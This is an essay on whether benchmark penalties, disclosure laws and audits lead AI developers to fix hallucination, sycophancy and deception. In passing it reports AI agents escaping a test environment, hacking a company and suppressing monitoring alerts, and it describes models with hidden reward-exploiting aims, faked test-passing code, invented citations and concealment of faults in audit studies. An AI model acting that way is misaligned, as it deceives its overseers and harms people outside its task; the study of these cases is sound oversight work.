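Under ordinary accuracy, in the first column of scores, the check lowers every model's score by 3 to 13 points out of 100, so a developer concerned with accuracy would leave it out. When the question states how answers are marked, the check raises every score, including at penalties of 3 and 9. At those two penalties, all four models score below zero without the check, worse than a program that always answers "I don't know", even though the question states the penalty for an error.

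The comparison slightly favors open rubrics. Abstaining can't raise a score when errors carry no penalty, so for the stated no-penalty condition the researchers changed the check to pick the better of the two answers. The small gains in that column come from having two attempts. The check also raises scores when evaluators apply a penalty of 1 without stating it. So the penalty alone is enough to make abstention worthwhile, and the benefit of stating it is that a cautious model no longer loses on accuracy.

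The experiment shows that scoring can reward abstention, but not that it leads developers to make underlying fixes, because the consistency check is a surface mitigation. An "I don't know" from a filter scores the same as one from a retrained model, and the researchers did not observe any developer choosing between the two.

Models may also learn to be careful only when a question states a penalty for wrong answers. Ordinary users don't state one, and Kalai and colleagues accept that questions without one are closer to real use. Testing models with and without the stated penalty would show whether the caution carries over. Simple marking also can't account for a hedged reply such as "I would guess 1987", which is often the most useful thing an honest model can say.

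### A public benchmark with a penalty

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. Its launch post, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), argues that scoring without a penalty encourages models to attempt every question and companies to train them to do so. Kalai and colleagues, who had circulated an earlier version of their paper that September, make much the same argument.

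The original benchmark had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how an AI agent writes the questions from authoritative sources and people review them. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the two main measures as follows:

- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and abstentions count as zero. This is a penalty of 1, so answering pays when a model is more than 50% sure.
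- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions.

A hallucination rate of 50% means that when a model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one half the time, not that half of all its answers were false. A model that gets 98 questions right and two wrong therefore has a rate of 100%.

AA-Omniscience also counts towards the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score out of 100. This partly does what Kalai and colleagues asked for, because the index is a headline number. VentureBeat describes the company's rankings as closely watched by developers and enterprise buyers. In version 5.0 of the index, AA-Omniscience has 15% of the weight, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate.

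Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions correctly without guessing, and its guesses on the rest are right one time in five. If it guesses, it gets another 8% of all the questions right and 32% wrong.

| | Guesses when it doesn't know | Abstains when it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 60% |
| Wrong answers | 32% | 0% |
| Net score | 36 | 60 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 0% |
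| Index points for accuracy (out of 10) | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Index points for not hallucinating (out of 5) | 0 | 5.0 |
| Total (out of 15) | 6.8 | 11.0 |

Guessing scores higher than abstaining on accuracy but much lower under the index weights. The weights also discourage guessing most in the models that know the most. This model doesn't know the answers to 40% of the questions, so even very lucky guessing would add less than 4 index points, while abstaining is worth 5. A model that knows only 10% of the answers could gain up to 9 points from guessing, and would score higher by always guessing than by abstaining if more than about 56% of its guesses were right.

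Five points out of 100 may be enough to influence a large company, because the leading models are often closer together than that. When Google released Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave it 53 points, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and one point ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol.

### How hallucination rates have moved

Artificial Analysis changed the benchmark's questions in October 2026. It removed those that most models already answered correctly and the 600 it had published, added new questions, and corrected others. The resulting version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, and its results are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

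| Developer | November 2025 | April 2026 | September 2026, old questions | By December 2026, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 26–28%; Claude Sonnet 4.5: 48% | Claude Opus 4.7: 36% | Claude Fable 5.1: 72.6% | Claude Fable 5.2: about 57% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: roughly 80% or more | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 50% | – | Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon: 4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: roughly 80% or more | GPT-5.5: 86% | GPT-6 Astra: at most about 63% | – |

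The April figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). The limit for GPT-6 Astra follows from its net score of 44 and the accuracy ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Astra ranked outside the top three, so it answered no more than about 65% of questions correctly.

Google's hallucination rate fell the most. Its Gemini 3 Pro led an early net-score ranking, but The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed this mainly to accuracy, and TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91% for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. The new questions can't explain the whole fall to 4%, because in September, before changing the questions, Artificial Analysis was already attributing Argon's gains partly to fewer hallucinations.

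Anthropic went the other way. Its models had the three lowest rates when the benchmark launched, but its later flagship models answer more questions when unsure. The Decoder reported a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis gave that model a net score of 37 and an accuracy of 61% at its highest effort setting, which imply a rate of about 61%. The amount of reasoning a tester allows may therefore also affect the rate.

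Claude Fable 5.1 shows why a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer may not deter a developer from releasing a model that gives more of them. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers and about 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net score stayed level. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5.1 would have scored about 3.6 points lower than Fable 5.

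### Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2

On the new questions, Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The 12-point difference is the share of questions it answers wrongly, which is about 57% of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly.

Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is far lower, at 4%, but Carbon also answers fewer questions, perhaps because it has less knowledge. Three versions of Fable 5.2 hold the top net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Carbon therefore scored at most 64, which with a 4% rate means it answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly. The table compares Fable 5.2 with a model that has Carbon's rate and an assumed accuracy of 60%.

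| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Carbon's 4% rate, assumed 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 79% | 60% |
| Wrong answers | 12% | 1.6% |
| Net score (penalty of 1) | 67 | 58.4 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 43 | 55.2 |
| Index points (out of 15) | 10.0 | 10.8 |

Fable 5.2 wins on the net score but loses on the other two. It is probably the better choice for writing a pub quiz, and the more cautious model is probably better for checking drug doses. But the penalty-of-3 row may be unfair to Fable 5.2, which might have abstained more often if the question had stated that penalty, and only an open-rubric test could show whether it is.

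A model with little factual knowledge can also easily achieve a low hallucination rate. On the old questions, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Artificial Analysis avoids rewarding this too heavily by giving accuracy twice the weight in the index.

### Did the scoring cause the changes?

The case that scoring changes what developers build rests mostly on Google. Its hallucination rate fell from 50% to 4% while AA-Omniscience counted towards Artificial Analysis' index, and Google benefited. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) placed Carbon first on the whole index and on four benchmarks, including AA-Omniscience. The low rate also brought publicity, with the headline of Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calling Carbon the frontier model least likely to hallucinate. Developers clearly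 pay attention to Artificial Analysis' tests, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access to models before release.

The best evidence would be a developer saying that it trained for these scores. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an editorial on a machine-run website, examines Google's wording about hedging in the Argon launch post. The wording suggests that Google had thought about how its model expresses doubt, but it can't establish that a benchmark was the reason. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a net score that subtracts a point for each error. At least one developer had therefore adopted penalty scoring in its own reports by early 2026, and the hallucination rates of its flagship models rose afterwards.

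Anthropic's record also complicates the claim that the benchmark changed what developers build. Its models were already the most cautious when AA-Omniscience launched, so something else must have made them cautious. The company's own priorities or demand from business customers could explain it, and similar influences may have affected Google in 2026. Developers facing the same index then moved in opposite directions, which suggests that its 5% weight for not hallucinating has at most a small effect.

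A simpler explanation for rising net scores is that models know more. Among models whose parameters are public, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a strong relationship between size and accuracy on AA-Omniscience, and it attributed Fable 5's lead in June mainly to higher accuracy. A developer can raise its net score by building a larger model that is no more willing to admit ignorance. Size doesn't explain a hallucination rate of 4% as easily, because that rate is calculated only from questions the model didn't answer correctly.

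Penalty scoring plausibly contributed to Google's change, but nobody has shown that it did. Even if it did, Google could have reached the 4% rate either by improving Carbon's general sense of what it knows or by teaching the model to decline short factual questions that look difficult. The research on automated fixes in the previous section found that training against a single benchmark can produce large gains on it and almost none on other tests of the same fault.

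Artificial Analysis guards against the crudest version of this, memorising published answers, by keeping most of its questions private and comparing models' scores on the public and private ones. Across 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, the average difference was 0.2 points. The public questions in that version had only just been published, so the figure mainly shows that the two sets are equally hard. If models later score higher on the public questions than on the private ones, memorisation would be the likely reason. The comparison can't detect a model that has only learned the style of the test.

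### Other ways to score hallucinations

Other hallucination tests could show whether an improvement on AA-Omniscience is general. Vectara, a software company, runs a leaderboard that ranks models by how often they add unsupported claims when summarising a document. CodingFleet, a blog that lists both sets of results, points out that the two tests measure different things. If Google's training made its models less likely to invent facts in general, their results on Vectara's test should improve too.

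Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, asks models to state their confidence and reports how far that confidence differs from their accuracy. Kalai and colleagues explain that this is a poor measure of hallucination because a model could answer every question wrongly, report 0% confidence each time, and have no calibration error.

Artificial Analysis applies a harsher rule in Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a test of legal work separate from the index. An AI agent reads case documents and produces work such as a memo. Three AI judges mark the work against a list of criteria and check it against the source documents. A single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero, even if the work meets every criterion. Similarly, in legal practice, one invented case can ruin an otherwise good brief.

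Agents can still gain by bluffing under this rule. The main score gives credit only for work that meets every criterion, so a memo that omits a required fact also gets zero if the judge notices the gap. An agent that can't find the fact loses nothing by inventing it, and gains if the invention happens to be right. The rule does deter agents from inventing material that the criteria don't ask for. To deter them from inventing required facts, the test would have to give some credit to a memo that openly says what is missing, or score a false memo below zero.

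### Faults that these benchmarks miss

Penalty scoring needs an answer key, so it works best for short factual questions. Sycophancy usually appears when a user has an opinion, a plan or hurt feelings, and AA-Omniscience questions contain none of these. A model could decline to answer every tax law question it doesn't know and still praise a user's hopeless business plan.

Changing how benchmarks score wrong answers can't address deception, because the grader only compares an answer with the key and has no information about what the model knew. A model that says "I don't know" gets a zero whether it lacks the answer or is withholding it because an honest reply would be inconvenient. If penalties for wrong answers made abstention more attractive, false claims of ignorance could become more common without affecting the hallucination rate.

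Some other parts of the index may even reward deceptive work. AA-Briefcase, which tests agents on long office projects, carries 15% of the weight, three times as much as not hallucinating. In its pass-or-fail checks, the judge sees the finished work but not the source files it cites. Artificial Analysis instructs the judge to assess whether citations are present, specific and well formed, and not to fail an item just because it can't check the source. An agent that invents a convincing citation can therefore pass a check it would have failed by honestly leaving the citation out.

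## Do disclosure requirements lead to better models?

A disclosure requirement makes a developer publish its own account of how it tested a model and what it found, but lets the developer decide what to do about the results. California, New York and the European Union have all passed disclosure laws for advanced AI, but none requires developers to publish how often their models hallucinate, flatter users or deceive them. Nobody has yet shown that such a law made a model more honest. Studies of restaurants, hospitals and factories suggest that disclosure sometimes improves quality, though in some cases only the published figures improve.

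### How publishing a fault could lead to a fix

Disclosure requirements could improve models by helping buyers choose between them. A hospital that wants a chatbot for its pharmacists could compare published hallucination rates and choose the model with the lowest rate, which would give the other developers a reason to retrain theirs. This can work only if the rates are comparable and buyers see them before signing a contract.

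Researchers, journalists and regulators can also use what a developer publishes. Suppose a system card shows that a company tested for sycophancy only by asking "Are you sure?" after correct answers. A researcher could test whether the model praises bad business plans, publish the results and press the company to respond. The researcher needs to know how the company ran its test, so a headline figure alone is little help.

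The third route works even if nobody outside the company reads the disclosure. Somebody has to build a test before the company can publish a result, and executives then see that result. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its release checks had no specific test for sycophancy when it shipped the flattering GPT-4o update. A duty to report sycophancy would have forced it to build one.

Buyers and critics raise P in the decision rule given earlier, but that favours fixing the underlying problem over a surface mitigation only if the published test gives different results for the two.

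### What the laws require

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Main public documents | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework; report on each new model | Summary of training data; some safety summaries under a voluntary code |
| Link to honesty | Models that deceive their own developer | Much as in California | Hallucination as a possible source of large-scale risk; mass manipulation |
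| Enforcer | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish its intended uses, a summary of their risk assessments and how much outsiders took part in them. They can put this in a system card.

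The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that cheated a million customers out of $50 refunds would do $50 million of damage, far below that threshold. The act doesn't mention hallucination or sycophancy. It does cover a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer must report such an incident to the state within 15 days, but the report stays confidential.

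SB 53 also forbids developers from making false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk and compliance with their own frameworks. Legislators narrowed this ban to exempt reasonable statements made in good faith and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For the smallest company subject to the full duties, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Because a large developer can also owe a penalty for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise little there.

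New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act into line with California's law. The act also gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, so New York could require more detail without passing another law. The Attorney General can sue large developers over missing reports or false statements, but private citizens cannot, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

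Most of the information that the EU's AI Act requires from developers goes to authorities and deployers rather than the public. Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data, keep technical documentation for the authorities, and tell deployers about the model's capabilities and limitations. The information given to deployers could help them choose a more honest model, though the act sets no standard test of honesty. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those large enough to affect a whole society.

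A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter addresses honesty more directly than either American law does. It lists a tendency to hallucinate among the possible sources of systemic risk, and it requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which includes deceiving large populations. But the full safety reports go to the Commission's AI Office, and signatories publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, so a published summary would probably never mention that a chatbot praises weak essays.

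The EU also has by far the largest penalty. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined €300 million, more than the cost of fixing a fault in the earlier example. But none of these penalties rises with the number of false answers, and in California a developer that accurately published a very high hallucination rate would owe nothing.

### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the act taking effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating the act and OpenAI's own safety commitments by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

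In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The state sued OpenAI that November, but the title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

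California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows outsiders using a developer's disclosures. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the complaint draws on OpenAI's admission that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. The state also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and that its lack of transparency hides the full extent of the problem. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. Other developers may conclude that candour is risky, since a frank report can later be used as evidence against them.

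### What a company tells its investors

A developer that sells shares to the public faces stricter liability for what it writes. In the United States, it must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, that describes the business and its main risks. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the statement was false or misleading about something material when it took effect, without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Directors and underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care, which gives them a reason to question the research team's claims.

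In an amended S-1 dated November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The threshold does not concern honesty, but the filing is an example of a developer stating a judgement about its models' risks in a document that can carry this liability.

The same could happen with honesty. If a developer states in its S-1 that its models have become more truthful while its internal tests show the opposite, and the shares fall when the tests leak, investors would have a strong case. But a fact is material only if a reasonable investor would care about it, and investors care mostly about money. If flattery keeps users coming back, a sycophantic model may be good for the share price. A general warning that models can make mistakes may also satisfy the lawyers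 without giving users any new information.

### What developers disclose now

The best record of disclosure by AI companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers of foundation models (general-purpose models on which other products can be built) on 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the results of all three editions.

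| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents that the researchers collected |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that the companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Company reports for seven; the researchers' own search for six |

The rise in 2024 is fairly good evidence that a public scorecard can prompt disclosure. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and some set up internal procedures for answering the questions. But much of the increase came from the new method, which let companies earn points by putting information in a report written for the index.

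The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The index added companies that had never taken part, including xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each. It also changed many of the indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that several of them became stricter. Scores also fell at companies that appeared in both editions, by 2 points at Amazon, 5 at Anthropic, 6 at Google, 14 at OpenAI, 29 at Meta and 37 at Mistral, but the stricter indicators could account for the smaller drops. Some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

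Commercial pressure seems to explain some of the differences in scores. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which can ask for documents before they buy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low score but gain little from a high one. Companies that signed the EU code scored slightly higher than others, but more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

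The index measures openness rather than quality, so a company could score 95 with a dishonest model. None of the 100 indicators mentions hallucination, sycophancy or deception. Some would still help an outsider judge a developer's claim to have fixed its model, such as those on whether the developer reports the effect of its mitigations and whether others can reproduce its risk tests. Another covers how far the training data overlap with the test questions, which no company disclosed adequately.

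System cards can fill part of the gap. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on a test designed to provoke them. It also said deceptive replies had fallen from 4.8% for its earlier model o3 to 2.1% for GPT-5. These were OpenAI's own tests, so a buyer couldn't use the figures to compare GPT-5 with Claude or Gemini, and OpenAI could change the tests for its next model.

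There is no good count of how many system cards report honesty tests, or of how often developers drop a test after a bad result. The nearest evidence is Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which finds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, a category that includes fairness and privacy as well as truthfulness.

### Restaurants, hospitals and factories

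In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades for hygiene to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared restaurants before and after the change, using differences in when cities within the county made displaying the grades compulsory. Inspection scores rose, and customers began to respond to hygiene. An A raised a restaurant's revenue by about 5.7%, while a C lowered it by about 1%. Hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20% relative to the rest of California, which suggested that kitchens had really become cleaner.

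For years, restaurant hygiene grades in Southern California were the standard example of disclosure working. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the illness figures with more data. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck the region shortly before grading began, so illness was likely to fall anyway. It fell in the same way in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. There is still evidence that customers noticed the grades, but not that the grades reduced illness.

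In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published hospital report cards with death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan et al., 1994) reports that New York's adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. But surgeons could also improve their figures by turning away patients whose illness the adjustment didn't fully capture. In a survey of Pennsylvania doctors by Schneider and Epstein (1996), 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

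*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) measured the overall effect of the report cards. It used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to compare elderly heart attack patients in the two states with report cards to those in other states. It included patients whether or not they had surgery, so surgeons could not make the results look better by turning down risky operations. After the report cards appeared, bypass operations shifted towards healthier patients. Spending rose, and outcomes became worse overall, especially for the sickest.

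Peterson and colleagues (1998), however, found no sign in *The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling* that elderly New Yorkers had lost access to surgery. Deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% in the state between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. Dranove and colleagues' design accounts better for which patients get surgery because it includes those who never had an operation, but it covers only the first few years, and hospitals may have improved later.

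The US Toxics Release Inventory makes factories report how much of each listed chemical they release. The first figures came out in 1989, and reported releases fell by almost half over the following decade. Investors seem to have contributed to this decline. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

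The whole country started reporting at once, so there is no unaffected group of factories to compare against, and other environmental laws were tightening in the same years. The factories also supplied the figures themselves. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, checked these figures against government air monitors and found that large reported reductions didn't always show up in the air. Factories using less than a set amount of a chemical did not have to report it. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear 2008) estimates that as much as 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts could reflect factories falling below that threshold. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations creates a similar gap, because a developer that learns to train strong models with less computing power can fall below it and become exempt.

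### When a better number means a better model

A developer can lower a language model's published error rate by blocking hard questions, much as a surgeon can lower a published death rate by turning away sick patients. Suppose a medical chatbot receives 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones, and gets 1% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones wrong. If it answers everything, it makes 8 + 60 = 68 errors, a rate of 6.8%. If the developer adds a filter that blocks 150 of the hard questions, chosen at random, the chatbot makes 8 + 15 = 23 errors in 850 answers, and the published rate falls to 2.7%.

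The filter does not improve the model itself. Users avoid 45 wrong answers but lose 105 right ones, and anyone who rephrases a question to get past the filter faces the same 30% risk of a wrong answer. A rule that required developers to disclose only the error rate would reward this filter. Dranove and colleagues' solution applies well here. Developers would count every question users ask, including those the model declines, and publish right answers, wrong answers and refusals together.

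The restaurant and factory studies suggest other safeguards. Customers saw hygiene grades at the door as they decided where to eat, but a system card can run to hundreds of pages, and few people read one before opening a chatbot. Large business buyers are more likely to read them. The pollution figures had to be checked against air monitors, and an AI developer's figures likewise need to be checked against a test that someone else runs.

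I expect disclosure to work best for hallucination, where tests have answer keys and buyers can understand the results. Sycophancy is harder to reduce this way because measures of it disagree and some customers enjoy it. For deception, a published rate covers only the cases the developer caught, so a company with weak monitoring could look more honest than one that searched hard.

### Can AI disclosure defeat its own purpose?

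Some legal scholars doubt that disclosure suits AI at all. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) ask whether companies can comply with any proposed rule, and whether compliance would materially reduce the harm at a feasible cost. Their group includes Daniel Ho, who re-examined the restaurant grades, and two researchers who co-wrote the Transparency Index.

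Guha and colleagues argue that a disclosure rule may require information nobody can collect. For example, to report how often a model deceives people in ordinary use, a developer would have to know what was true and what the model had evidence for in millions of private conversations. They also argue that an agency needs technical expertise to decide which information matters and to verify what companies send. Without that expertise, the agency might not notice if a company chose an easy test.

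They argue that even a feasible rule can be ineffective or self-defeating, or place a disproportionate burden on the companies it covers. Publishing the questions in an honesty test, for example, lets developers train on them. A rule that made every developer publish its score on one fixed test would encourage the narrow training described earlier, and the rising scores would reassure the public.

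Companies also object that disclosure requirements can expose trade secrets. xAI sued California over a separate law that makes developers describe their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). This objection is weaker against honesty tests, which reveal how a model behaves rather than how the developer built it.

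Standard measures address some of Guha and colleagues' objections. A regulator can name a few tests, fix the conditions and require every large developer to report the results in the same form, including results with filters and added instructions removed. It doesn't need to know how often a model misleads people in every setting. It can publish the method and some sample questions while keeping the other questions secret and replacing them regularly. A revenue threshold like California's spares small companies most of the cost.

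*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while the technology is still changing quickly. Companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence behind them, and government bodies gain the power to check. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also helped write Guha and colleagues' article and has since joined Anthropic. The report accepts that California still has to improve its ability to carry out evaluations, so the state cannot yet do much of the checking this approach depends on.

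Neither reply solves the problem of deception, because no standard test can yet establish what a model "knew" across ordinary conversations. For hallucination and sycophancy, though, the obstacles look practical, and a state could start with a short list of tests. The state would still have to check whether the published figures were true. SB 53 requires large developers to report how much they involved outside evaluators, but a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

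## Can an outside audit tell a real fix from a cosmetic one?

An auditor can check a developer's published figures against evidence that the public never sees. Whether the auditor can tell a real fix from a cosmetic one depends mostly on what the developer lets the auditor do. In blind experiments, auditors missed many faults that researchers had hidden, and sometimes reported faults in models where researchers had hidden none. Real audits so far have been better at correcting a developer's claims than at changing how it trains its models.

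### What each kind of access reveals

If a developer announces that its model has stopped inventing court cases, an auditor with black-box access can check whether the fix extends to other subjects by asking questions the developer didn't write. The developer could train on those questions if it saw them, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends secure test environments where the developer can't watch or influence the auditor's work.

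Good answers might come from a filter, so the auditor also needs the developer to switch off the filters and remove the added instructions. If the model then invents cases again, the fix was cosmetic. Access to older versions of the model also helps, because the auditor can test the model from before and after the retraining with the same questions.

Access to a model's internals matters most for detecting deception, because an auditor can look for signs that the model is writing one thing while internally representing another. The auditor could also suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested and see whether it behaves worse, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

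Training records show what the developer changed, including whether it trained the model on material similar to the test. An outsider could not have learned this from Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate. Interviews can provide information the records leave out, such as which fixes failed, who objected to a release, and whether staff follow the written procedure.

Even a careful audit can cover the wrong version of a model. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer runs many versions of its models at once, so an auditor may approve the best-behaved one and never see a riskier one. The company may also change a system prompt or loosen a filter the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical patterns in the models' outputs to confirm that the audited model is the one the public uses.

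### How much an auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI models, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels differ in how much the auditor can see and how far they must rely on the company's good faith. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
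| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Questions to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Removal of all mitigations; samples of training data and test records; interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
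| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Full access to every model, the training data and internal decisions | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the computer chips, unannounced inspections | Almost nothing | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 audit can expose a glaring gap between a company's policy and its documents, but not deliberate concealment. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests and can catch the company publishing only favourable results. AAL-2 is also the lowest level at which an auditor could properly apply all three tests of an underlying fix, because it combines independent questions, removal of every mitigation and a look at some of the training data. A developer could still pass by keeping the incriminating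 training data out of the sample the auditor sees.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, were not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At AAL-3, an auditor must be able to confirm that the company has reported every large training run. That means accounting for the company's computing power, and there is no easy way to do that. The auditor also needs years of access to trade secrets. One software system that lets an auditor test a model while both sides keep their secrets had worked only on small models outside commercial use. AAL-4 would add hardware that can prove what it has computed, and tests that destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues thought that with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be possible in early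 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

The framework's levels are meant for serious safety and security risks, including errors that harm users, so an audit could follow the framework closely and still ignore everyday hallucination. The framework's list of risks covered all but a few of the 300 recent AI incidents it was compared with. One of those left out was a machine learning book with made-up citations, because the harm was too small.

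### Blind tests of auditors

Researchers can measure how good auditors are by training a fault into a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how its training was scored. But people can't repeat the test once they know the answer, so a few teams yield too few results to show which tools work best. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models for it to investigate.

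Each model had one of 14 hidden faults. Several were honesty problems: flattering the user, agreeing with users who are wrong, inventing citations about AI safety, and presenting code written only to pass the tests as a complete solution. The researchers also trained the models not to confess when asked. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its fault. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right, and they repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools.

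| What the agent could use | Runs in which it found the fault |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus results from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus many passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
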